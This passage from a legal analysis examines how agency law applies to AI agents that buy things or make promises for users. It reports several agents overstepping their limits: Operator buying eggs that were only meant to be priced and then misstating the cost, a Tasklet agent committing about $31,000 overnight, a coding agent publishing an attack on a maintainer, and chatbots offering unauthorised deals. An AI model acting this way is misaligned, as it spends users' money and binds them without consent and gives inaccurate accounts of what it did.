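| Provider's knowledge | Authorised, unless the provider knew that such users usually meant the total | Not authorised if the provider knew that the agent skipped calendars, and otherwise probably authorised |

Version 1 has the same result under all three, apart from the exceptions in the table. The agent had actual authority, the booking binds the user, and the user bears the $400 difference unless someone else has a duty to repay it.

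The outcome of Version 2 depends more on the standard. Under the human standard, the agent had no actual authority to book in the wrong city, so the seller would have to return the $600 unless it could show apparent authority or ratification. But if the calendar itself was wrong because the user had left an old entry in it, and the agent followed that entry, the agent's reading was reasonable and the user bears the loss, much as the lender did in *Smith*.

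Under the reasonably built standard, the provider might offer an explanation that no human assistant would have. It may have designed the agent to open calendars only on request, to protect users' privacy. If competent designers commonly made that choice, the agent might not have had notice of the city. But it would still have known that the message named none, so it should have asked. The provider's-knowledge standard gives the least satisfactory answer, since the booking could bind the user simply because nobody had yet noticed the fault.

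If a court instead treats the AI as a tool, section 2.02 does not release the user from either booking. Whether the misreading was reasonable or careless would then matter mainly in the user's claim against the provider.

### Whether the provider can use the agent's defence

In *Smith*, the rule protected an agent from a claim by his own principal. Software doesn't need that protection, but its provider would like it, and might argue that if a human agent isn't liable for a reasonable misreading, a company whose software misreads an instruction in the same way shouldn't be either.

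This view has some merit. The user chose the words, knew the intended meaning, and could have avoided the loss in version 1 by adding "in total". The provider could not have known what this user had in mind. If it had to pay for every reasonable misreading, it would in effect be insuring users against their own vagueness, and careful users would share the cost through higher prices.

But Smith interpreted one client's letters, whereas a provider decides in advance how its agent will treat gaps in all its users' instructions, including whether it will stop and ask before it pays. The provider can also change that design once it sees which misreadings recur. The human agent's defence also comes with duties to obey the principal and put the principal's interests first. A provider whose service terms deny that it is anyone's agent would be claiming the defence without accepting those duties.

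If a court found that the provider was the user's agent, the defence would apply directly, provided that acting without asking was reasonable. The provider could probably meet that condition in version 1, at least if the search showed no cheap rooms. In version 2 it would have to explain why its system booked a city that the user had not named and the calendar did not show.

The provider usually won't need the defence, because a user who wants the $400 back must first find a rule that requires the provider to pay. A reasonable misreading does not by itself prove that the provider was negligent, the product was defective or the provider broke its contract.

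## Telling a misreading from overreach

Under the rule in *Smith*, the principal bears the loss when an agent picks one of two fair meanings. The rule does not protect an agent whose act falls outside every fair meaning. The agent then has no actual authority, and the instruction's vagueness is no longer a reason to leave the loss with the person who wrote it. A court dealing with an AI agent has to decide whether the act fits any fair meaning of the instruction, often from a line or two of text and a record of what the software did next.

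### Evidence of what the user allowed

Section 2.02 of the *Restatement* sets a test of reasonable understanding but no checklist, so a court can consider any stated limit, the purpose of the task, the size of the act, trade customs and the parties' earlier dealings.

A stated limit is the strongest evidence of whether an agent misread an instruction or overreached. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to comply with all the principal's lawful instructions, so an assistant with a $700 limit can't spend $750 for a room with a better view. But a limit can be ambiguous too. If a website lists a room at $690 and the guest must pay another $50 in city tax at the desk, a reasonable assistant might think the limit applied to the listed price. A court should treat that like any other misreading.

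Staying within a limit doesn't prove that the agent had authority. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that keeps to a family's $5,000 holiday budget but books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

Access to money also doesn't show how the agent is allowed to use it. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who wrote in 1983 that an agent is allowed to use a power for fewer purposes than the power makes possible. Visa describes controls that let users set spending limits and approval rules for its network to enforce. But a user who sets a $5,000 card limit and then asks for a room at around $200 hasn't approved a $5,000 room.

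The purpose of a task can also put part of a deal outside the agent's authority. In an example from Open Casebook, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement for them. If the seller is Paul's old enemy from school and adds a clause that sends Paul's claims over bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign that contract, because no reasonable person would think an instruction to buy books covered it. An AI agent can face the same problem when a seller bundles the product it is looking for with something else.

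The size and reversibility of a payment affect how much permission a reasonable reader would infer from silence. Nobody needs to mention a 25-cent bag fee when ordering groceries, but few people who wanted to make a five-figure payment would leave it out. An agent also has more reason to ask before a non-refundable purchase than before one the user can cancel the next morning.

Custom can widen or narrow an instruction. In *Smith*, the local habit of paying assessments in instalments supported the agent's reading. If hotels near a conference normally sold rooms only with a ticket to the event, a request for a room might include the ticket.

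Earlier purchases are easy to misjudge as evidence of what a user has authorised. Fifty approved grocery orders show what the user likes to buy, but they also show that the agent asked each time. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, a Visa executive predicts that after a thousand approved purchases the agent will offer to stop checking. A user who accepts has given a new instruction, but its scope depends on what the agent had been buying until then, so agreeing to unchecked grocery orders doesn't authorise an unchecked $3,000 package.

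### A dozen eggs and a sponsorship at Davos

In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through its own web browser. According to his article, which the NZ Herald also ran, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. He logged in to his grocery accounts so that Operator could search them, but didn't think about the credit cards saved there.

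Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to the delivery service Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43.

"Find" can mean "get", as in "find me a taxi", so Fowler's first message left a little room for doubt. His second message removed that doubt by allowing Operator to add eggs so it could check a price, which makes sense only if he had not yet decided to buy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes the request as a price comparison, which is the fair reading of the two messages together. Even a shopper who wanted the cheapest eggs delivered would not have paid $3 extra for priority service.

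OpenAI's safeguards are also part of the context. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions, and OpenAI admitted to Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Giving a login to a system designed to ask before it pays is not agreeing to a purchase, so buying the eggs was overreach, though on a small scale.

The Davos case involved far more money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises a March 2026 New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly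 4,000 euros to attend.

Heyneman, who runs a San Francisco startup, was using an agent from Tasklet. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, says such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. To test it, a court would need Heyneman's exact words. It would also need to know what the money was for, because CBS describes it as the price of the speaking slot, while Yao describes a sponsorship that may or may not have included a slot.

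On either account the commitment looks like overreach. Someone who will settle for meetings is not offering to pay any price for a speaking slot. The request apparently didn't mention money, and waiting for Heyneman to wake up would have taken a few hours. Evidence that Davos speakers normally pay would support the agent's side, since arranging a slot might then include discussing a fee, but it would hardly justify agreeing to one overnight.

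### Yao's four questions

Yao proposes sorting such cases with the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's messages, the agent's output and tool calls, its intermediate reasoning and any changes in the system. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared plans, in which people who act together fit their smaller plans around each other's. Users often rely on an agent as if it shared their plans, though Yao does not claim that it does. Yao therefore argues that a court should look for the point where the agent's steps stopped fitting the plan the user had endorsed.

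The court would take the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions about it:

1. Does the log contain an overall goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yao includes steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

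If the step served the user's goal but lacked authorisation, Yao treats it as an unauthorised means and applies the legal test for independent contractors. If no chain connects the step to the goal, or the agent pursued a new final aim that it never put to the user, Yao calls the step "autonomous drift" and applies the doctrine of frolic and detour. Crossing a high-risk boundary creates a duty to get confirmation but does not determine which category applies. Software that a person directs step by step, such as a calculator, falls outside the scheme and under ordinary product law.

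One strength of this method is that it classifies each step rather than the whole incident. Yao discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its code was rejected. Its operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog. The agent was following instructions when it submitted the code, but writing the attack was closer to drift.

The egg purchase is harder to classify, even though it is a fairly easy case of overreach. If Fowler's goal was to compare prices, buying the eggs did not advance it, so the purchase was a new aim. If his goal was to get cheap eggs, the purchase was the obvious last step. The second question therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the goal, which the parties dispute.

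The questions also help little in deciding whether the user authorised a step. In version 1 of the hotel booking, the user set a goal, the $600 room served it, and the agent had permission to use the card. The agent then made a non-refundable payment without confirmation. Yao concedes that when a user authorises an outcome broadly, the wording can "point both ways". The answer then depends on whether the means was part of a shared plan or a route the agent never presented to the user.

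The agent never presented the $600 room to the user either. Under Yao's approach, the provider might be responsible for the booking, although agency law would probably treat it as authorised.

### Whether leaving the means open protects the user

An employer controls, or has the right to control, how an employee works. A client who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result. This difference affects who has to pay for torts, which are civil wrongs such as careless driving. An employer has to pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, but a client is generally not liable for a contractor's.

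In Yao's view, a user who asks for a speaking slot resembles the client, because the user chooses neither the people the agent contacts nor the terms it offers. If the agent then picks a means that is wrongful, financially binding or otherwise high-risk, the developer or deployer that gave it such wide powers should bear the loss. Users may share the fault if they knowingly granted blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

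This reasoning suits torts better than contracts. Section 7.07 of the *Restatement* defines an employee by control over the "manner and means" of work, but only for tort liability. The *Restatement*'s definitions of actual and apparent authority do not mention such control. Ireland's firm in Mauritius was an independent business that found its own ship, yet Livingston still lost his case after refusing the sugar. People hire brokers and lawyers partly to avoid choosing the means themselves, and the contracts those agents make within their authority still bind the client.

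In contract law, leaving the means open usually gives the agent more authority, because section 2.02 covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the objective. A user who writes "book whatever you think best" has authorised more than a user who names a hotel. If an open request released the user from the contract, users would benefit from giving less specific instructions. Kolt quotes a similar objection, that under a control test operators could "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

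Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that agency law stops principals from using agents to escape the consequences of their choices. In a passage Kolt quotes, Dalley limits the principal's responsibility to foreseeable consequences. A user can easily foresee that an agent might book a more expensive room than they hoped for, but would find it much harder to foresee that a request for meetings will lead to a promise of 24,000 francs, at least until such incidents are common knowledge.

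Yao does not need the contractor analogy to reach the conclusion about Davos. Yao also writes that a general request for speaking access or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. That is a sound view about actual authority, but it explains only why Heyneman should not owe the money, not why Tasklet should.

Software cannot pay for its own promises, so Yao puts the company that equipped it in the contractor's place. This substitution needs separate support from negligence or product liability law. Yao offers some by proposing a standard of care that would require confirmation before high-risk acts.

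### Frolic and detour

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does with the company van. A driver who goes a few streets out of the way to buy lunch is on a detour, and the employer usually remains liable for an accident. If the driver takes the van to the coast for the weekend, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable.

Yao applies the same idea to an agent that replaces the user's aim with another. The clearest example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm without being asked. Yao argues that the user's responsibility then ends completely, and that the developer becomes strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for designing a system that could leave the plan without checking.

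The frolic doctrine fits most mistaken purchases poorly. Under section 7.07, an employee's act falls outside the job when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Software has no legally recognised intention, so Yao has to rely on the chain of steps in the log instead. Most bad purchases also still serve the user's purpose in some way, and an employee who breaks a spending rule to get the employer's work done is not on a frolic.

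In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that no computer outside science fiction would "embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt quotes the remark and notes that she made it decades before today's agents. The coding agent's attack on the maintainer is closer to a frolic than any hotel booking, since it had little to do with fixing bugs.

California law may limit the argument even there. Yao notes that a 2025 statute, AB 316, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A user in California would therefore need to show more than that the agent departed from the plan.

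Whether a purchase is classed as "unauthorised means" or "frolic" makes little difference to the contract. The agent lacked actual authority in both cases, so the seller would need to rely on apparent authority or ratification.

### When the provider holds the log

The provider usually keeps the fullest record of what the agent did, and it may also be the company the user wants to sue. Yao recognises this conflict of interest. If the log is missing or selective, Yao would let a court treat the gap as evidence of defective design, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. The court could also draw an adverse inference, that is, assume the missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

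Those remedies make sense when the user sues the provider, but they may be harder to obtain than Yao suggests. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an adverse inference over lost electronic records only if a party intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion of logs would not normally meet that test. The user would have to rely instead on the argument about defective design.

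Some gaps also have a good explanation. Operator stops recording while the user types a password, for example, which protects the user.

An adverse inference does not help in a dispute between the user and the seller, because neither of them controlled the log. A party that relies on an agent's authority generally has to prove it, so a missing log would tend to hurt the seller. But if the court treats the AI as a tool, the purchase is by default the user's own act, and the user needs the evidence.

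Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it really operated, so even a complete log can mislead. This affects Yao's second question, which is answered partly from the subgoals the agent declares. An agent that writes "this package includes a room, so it meets the request" has linked the purchase to the goal, even if it bought the package for another reason. Messages, tool calls and payments are safer evidence. Operator reported that the eggs had cost $19.68, but Fowler knew the real figure from other records.

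Those other records will often be enough in a small dispute. The user has the original message, the seller has the order and the card issuer has the payment. Fowler's two messages and the itemised charges show that Operator went too far, and no internal log would change that.

A signed record could settle more. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Wagman describes, uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman adds that a signature cannot prove the agent interpreted the user correctly. In the hotel example, it could prove that the user wrote "never spend more than $700", but not whether "$200" meant each night or the whole stay.

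### The $3,000 package with and without a limit

In version 3, the user wanted a hotel room and the package contained one, so a chain connects the goal to the purchase and the agent was not on a frolic. But the purchase exceeded the $700 limit, and the agent paid without confirmation. Yao would treat the package as an unauthorised means and hold the provider responsible. A user who has set a limit can hardly have granted blanket authority to spend. Agency law also treats the purchase as overreach.

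The agent had no authority to buy any part of the package, not just the last $2,300 of it. In the overnight-mail example, the principal wanted the delivery and the dispute was about the extra $50. Here the agent bought a different product, and the fact that it included a room does not make the $3,000 contract authorised up to $700.

Suppose the user never mentioned $700 and wrote only, "Book me a hotel near the conference, three nights, around $200." Yao's questions no longer give a clear answer. The package still serves the goal, the agent has access to the card, and the user has not forbidden the purchase. Only the lack of confirmation counts against the purchase, and under Yao's rule that does not determine how to classify the step.

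The ordinary evidence of authority is more useful. Even on the reading most favourable to the agent, the user expected to pay about $600, and "around" does not cover five times that amount. The user asked for a place to stay, not admission to a conference they may already have paid to attend. Like the arbitration clause in Adam's contract, the rest of the package came attached to something the agent was allowed to buy.

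The missing limit is not permission. According to a *Restatement* comment that Kolt quotes, an agent's fiduciary duty means the principal need not add explicit prohibitions to an instruction. The purchase is therefore still overreach, although the user's case is weaker than it would be with a written limit.

Other facts could change the result:

| Instruction | Circumstances | Likely classification |
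|---|---|---|
| Around $200, no limit | Ordinary rooms cost $600 and the package costs $3,000 | Overreach |
| Around $200, no limit | Ordinary rooms cost $700 and the package costs $750 | Reasonable misreading, if the user had not already bought a ticket |
| No price at all | The user chose the same $3,000 package through the agent last year | Reasonable misreading, if the user did not want it this time |
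| No price at all | Every other room near the conference has sold out | Careless misreading, if the agent could have asked |

The sold-out conference is the hardest of these cases, because the package may be the only way to do what the user asked. Someone giving the opening speech might gladly pay $3,000 for it, while someone who could stay with a friend in the city would not. The assistant can't tell from the message which of these users it has, and the price alone is a good reason to doubt that a request for a hotel room covers the package. A careful assistant would ask first, even at some risk of losing the last room.

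## When a counterparty can hold the user to an unauthorised act

The seller in version 3 accepted an order for the $3,000 package without knowing about the user's $700 limit. Agency law gives such a seller several ways to hold a principal to a deal the agent had no actual authority to make. The main one is apparent authority. The others are estoppel, a rule about undisclosed principals, and ratification.

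The rules that let a seller hold the user to an unauthorised purchase matter mostly if a court applies agency law to the AI, directly or by analogy. If the court treats the AI as only a tool, it starts from the view that the purchase was the user's own act, so the seller has less need of these rules.

### What the seller has to show

Section 2.03 of the *Restatement* requires that the seller reasonably believed the agent had authority and that this belief is traceable to the user's manifestations. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that the seller's belief counts, not the agent's. A private spending limit can therefore remove actual authority without affecting apparent authority. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) says that Australian law also treats internal limits as irrelevant unless someone communicates them to the third party.

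Ham notes in *Apparent Authority* that the seller doesn't have to prove it lost anything by relying on its belief that the agent was authorised. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A user who tells an AI agent to stop ordering from a supplier should therefore tell the supplier too.

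The American Law Institute's section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so it can apply to someone who was never an agent. It is doubtful that "actor" includes software, but the wording would make it easier for a court to apply the section to an AI agent by analogy.

### What connecting an account tells a seller

The manifestation is the hardest element to prove in version 3, because the seller did not see the user save a card, open a calendar or type a message.

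A principal can make a manifestation without speaking to the third party, though. Barnes (2021) quotes the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1891 that the public understands an agent employed by a principal to have "certain powers". A shop owner who puts someone behind the counter is telling customers that this person can sell. But a hotel can't see that someone has installed an AI agent unless the order reveals it.

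In practice, a merchant relies on what FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* calls a "stack of signals", such as a logged-in session, a credential from the AI platform, a payment authorisation and the customer's history. Each proves something narrower than authority to make the particular purchase, and many come from the platform. If the platform labels its agent a "verified buyer", that is the platform's statement, and it helps the merchant only if the user allowed the platform to make it on the user's behalf.

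How much a seller can infer depends on what the user did:

| What the user did | What the seller can fairly infer |
|---|---|
| Saved a card with the agent | The agent can pay, but not how much it may spend |
| Let the agent send messages from the user's own email address | The user wrote the message or let someone else write it |
| Linked the agent to the user's account with this seller | The agent may place ordinary orders on that account |
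| Paid for the agent's earlier orders without complaint | The agent may place similar orders |
| Told the seller that the agent handles their bookings | The agent may make the usual kinds of booking |

Past orders can suggest to a seller that the agent has more authority than the user gave it. A shop that has been paid for fifty grocery orders doesn't know that the agent asked the user to approve each one, so it can reasonably expect the next ordinary order to be authorised too.

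A new seller has no past dealings with the user to point to. In an example from FBT Gibbons, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner, and the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The usual supplier could have pointed to earlier purchases, but this merchant has only a valid session and a payment.

Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, considers it unsettled whether a consumer creates apparent authority by setting up an AI agent. The better view is that a saved card does not create it by itself. Otherwise, any agent that could pay would appear to have authority to buy anything the card could cover, and the user could do little to prevent it.

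### Whether it matters that the buyer is an AI

Many sellers won't know that an AI placed the order. If the agent fills in an ordinary web form with the user's name and card, the seller will assume that the user did it. Section 2.03, read literally, doesn't cover this case, because the seller has no belief about anyone's authority to act for the user. If the website is automated, possibly nobody at the seller's business saw the order or formed any belief about it. A court could still treat the seller's decision to accept such orders automatically as a belief that they are genuine.

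A seller that knows it is dealing with an AI also knows that AI agents make mistakes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered a similar issue when it looked at false statements by chatbots. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, the Taskforce's draft said liability could depend on whether it was clear the speaker was a chatbot, and whether that chatbot was well known to make things up.

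A seller's general knowledge that AI agents sometimes exceed their authority should not defeat its claim. Human agents do so too, and a booking channel built for AI agents would be of little use if every order through it were suspect. But a seller that knows it is dealing with software should be quicker to query a strange order, such as nine packages for one guest, since an email to the user would usually settle the matter.

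The seller's claim fails if the seller knew the agent's spending limit. If the order came with a signed record of the user's instruction, which Google's payment protocol can produce, and that record included "never spend more than $700", the seller could not reasonably believe the agent was allowed to spend $3,000.

### Estoppel and undisclosed principals

Section 2.05 of the *Restatement* may help a seller that cannot point to a manifestation. It can make a person liable if the seller changed its position for the worse because it believed a transaction was on that person's account. The seller must also show that the person caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

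This rule suits an AI that orders in the user's name, because the seller only has to have believed that the order came from the user. Carelessness is harder to prove in version 3 because the user set a limit, although a court might criticise them for giving a card to an agent that could pay without asking. The seller has a better case if the user sees a card alert, realises what happened and says nothing for a week while the hotel turns other guests away.

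Desai and Riedl distinguish an unidentified principal, whom the third party knows to exist but cannot name, from an undisclosed principal, whom the third party doesn't know exists. In both cases a human agent becomes a party to the contract along with the principal. The third party could not assess the principal's ability to pay, so it is entitled to hold the agent to the contract.

Unlike software, a provider can pay what is owed. Suppose the provider books the package through its own corporate account, pays with its own card and then bills the user, so the hotel thinks the provider is the customer. If the provider is acting as the user's agent, it owes the hotel the price as a party to the contract, whatever limit the user set.

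The hotel might also be able to pursue the user. Under section 2.06, an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that give an agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. A hotel would probably expect a travel-booking service to have authority to buy a conference package, so the $700 limit would not protect the user. If the provider isn't the user's agent, the provider is the buyer and has to try to recover the money from the user.

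### Keeping the room or staying silent

A user who was free to reject the package can lose that right by what they do next. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* defines ratification as the affirmance of a prior act "done by another".

A principal can affirm an act without saying so. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, examines fifteen Supreme Court decisions and concludes that a principal ratifies by approving the act, trying to take advantage of it or waiting too long to object. In each case the principal must know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter in requiring a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, so a few days' silence might not be enough.

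When an AI agent acts without authority, the main dispute could be over what the user knew. A user who checks in after seeing only a message that their room is confirmed hasn't ratified a $3,000 package. The same should be true if the agent received the full receipt and filed it without showing it to the user. If the agent's access to the receipt counted as the user's knowledge, the user would be treated as knowing about every unauthorised purchase as soon as the agent made it.

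A user who knows the price and attends the conference on the package's ticket has probably ratified the deal. *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, cites authority that a principal cannot split a transaction and accept only its benefits, so the user can't keep the room at $600 and reject the rest. They can offer to buy the room separately, but the hotel doesn't have to agree. A separate, smaller deal made later, such as Heyneman's payment to attend Davos, doesn't by itself ratify the original one.

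By contrast, a user who stays away receives no benefit. In 2017, a New York appeal court found no ratification for that reason in a dispute over an escrow agreement, according to the Commercial Division Blog. The user should still object promptly, because silence may support ratification under Harris's account or estoppel under section 2.05.

It is less clear whether anyone can ratify what software does. In the case about unwanted text messages that the American Law Institute describes, the Ninth Circuit held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent and did not claim to be. A court could reason that software is not "another" whose act the user can adopt.

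Lindley offers a way around this problem in *Delegated Contract Formation*. Lindley argues that if the agent has no authority and the principal doesn't ratify, no contract forms, and the third party's agreement has the effect of an offer that stays open for a limited time. A user who knowingly checks in on the package's terms could then be accepting the hotel's offer in person.

### Chatbots that promise too much

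A business that puts an AI agent in front of its customers manifests the agent's authority much more clearly than a user who saves a card, because the chatbot appears on the company's website, under its name, in a customer-service role. Hinojosa therefore argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that apparent authority should hold businesses to what their chatbots promise.

The best-known decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reached a similar result on different grounds. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline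 refused the discount.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another.

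The two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It did not find that the chatbot had apparent authority or that its promise was part of the contract. Enforcing the promise would have given Moffatt about the same sum, the difference between the two fares, but the legal basis affects what a customer must prove. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim, whereas care is no defence to a contract made with apparent authority. The decision is also a weak precedent for contract disputes, since Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them.

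The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany took a stricter approach in May 2026. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a beauty company's chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing directors as specialist doctors. The court treated the answers as the company's own conduct because the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. The company had shown this influence by changing the chatbot's instructions and adding a keyword filter after the complaint. The ruling concerned misleading advertising and led to an injunction, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise forms a contract. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision by June 2026 and noted that the German court had allowed an appeal.

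By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for a chatbot's developer in January 2026. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that when a user caught the general-purpose chatbot inventing a university campus, it replied that it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally effective expression of intent and, according to Sixth Tone, that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to express intent on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

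The court's reasoning about intent is too broad for ordinary commerce. A shop's ordering system can't form an intention either, but its sales still bind the shop. The lack of authorisation is a better reason, and the case would probably fail under section 2.03 as well. A company that offers a general question-answering program isn't suggesting that the program can promise compensation. An airline that puts a chatbot on its customer-service page, however, is inviting questions about fares.

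Even in customer service, some promises are too odd to rely on. Hinojosa describes a Reddit post about a small UK business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. A customer who has to spend an hour persuading a chatbot to offer a price has good reason to doubt that the business agreed to it.

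English law may allow claims like Moffatt's. In its final statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a person who adopts, authorises or holds out an AI's output may be liable for negligent misstatement, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the Taskforce's consultation did not cover contract formation, so the statement doesn't settle whether a deal made by a chatbot binds the business.

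Some businesses decide whether to honour what their AI offered a customer without waiting for a court. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the prices his AI had misquoted to customers. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer.

### The warranty that software cannot give

If none of these rules binds the user, a seller that dealt with a human agent would still have a claim against the agent. Under section 6.10 of the *Restatement*, someone who makes a contract on another person's behalf impliedly warrants that they have authority to do so. Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that the warranty applies even if the agent acted in good faith. An agent who breaks it owes damages, which can include the profit the seller expected from the deal.

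Woodward explains in *The Law of Quasi Contracts* that the warranty does not arise if an agent honestly discloses all the facts about their authority and lets the third party judge. In an example from *Liability Of Agent In Contract*, an agent shows a cattle seller a letter from the principal, and both wrongly read it as permission to buy. The seller has no claim because it relied on its own reading of the letter. An AI agent could protect its provider in the same way by showing the hotel the user's exact words.

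Kleinberger and the *Restatement* both hold that a program cannot be an agent, so nobody gives the warranty when software places the order. Requiring the provider to give it would close the gap. The provider decides whether its agent checks a purchase against the user's limit and whether it discloses that limit to sellers. It can also spread the cost of errors over many customers, whereas a small hotel may have to absorb the loss of a room on its busiest night.

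The argument against holding the provider liable is that it never told the hotel anything on its own behalf and may not have known about the purchase. Section 6.10 imposes liability without fault, which is a heavy burden for a company that sold a general-purpose tool. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, considering harm more generally, concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A provider could also avoid the warranty by having its agent state that it gives none, which section 6.10 allows.

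A narrower warranty would be easier to justify. It would make the provider liable to the seller only when the provider's system broke an express limit it had received from the user, such as a typed number, and not when it misread a vague instruction. American courts have not adopted this rule. Today, a seller seeking money from the provider would have to rely mainly on negligence, a contract with the provider, or proof that the provider was itself the user's agent.

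### The $3,000 package from the seller's side

Suppose the user has never dealt with this hotel, and the AI filled in the website's form with the user's name and card. The hotel's claim that the AI had apparent authority is weak, because the only manifestation it can point to is a card that worked. The hotel would have to return the $3,000 unless the user ratified the purchase or the hotel could prove estoppel. Card networks and banks apply their own rules about authority when the user disputes the charge.

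The hotel's position would be much stronger if the user had linked the agent to a loyalty account with the hotel and had paid for several conference packages the agent booked. Another package would look normal, and the hotel would have no reason to suspect a new $700 limit. The contract would probably bind the user, who would then need either a contract defence (such as a rule on mistakes or unexpected actions) or a claim against the provider.

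If the contract doesn't bind the user, the hotel's loss depends largely on how soon the user objects. If the user objects within the hour, with the conference still a month away, the hotel has time to sell the package to someone else. If the user objects on the first morning of the conference, the room has already been empty for a night. Under the narrower warranty, the provider would owe the hotel its lost profit on the package, less whatever the hotel earned by reselling the remaining nights.

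## Escaping the contract: mistake and unexpected actions

If a court treats the AI as a tool, or the seller proves apparent authority, the purchase counts as the user's own. The user then has a contract with the hotel and owes the price unless another rule lets them undo the deal. American law has an old doctrine of mistake and a narrow statutory right to correct electronic errors. International bodies have also drafted rules for automated systems, but these are templates, not yet law.

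### When only one side is mistaken

LibreTexts' *Mistake* defines a mistake as a false belief about a fact, and calls it unilateral when only one party makes it. Any mistake in the three hotel bookings is unilateral, since the hotel knows what it is selling and at what price. Courts are cautious about undoing a contract for a unilateral mistake, because the other party may have done nothing wrong and may have turned other customers away.

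Section 153 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) allows the mistaken party to cancel if four conditions are met:

1. The mistake existed when the parties made the contract, and it concerned a basic assumption on which the mistaken party made it.
2. The mistake has a material effect on the agreed exchange that is adverse to that party.
3. That party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
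4. Either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (grossly unfair), or the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it by its own fault.

Under section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract assigns it to them, if they knew their knowledge of the relevant facts was limited but treated it as sufficient, or if a court assigns it to them because doing so is reasonable in the circumstances.

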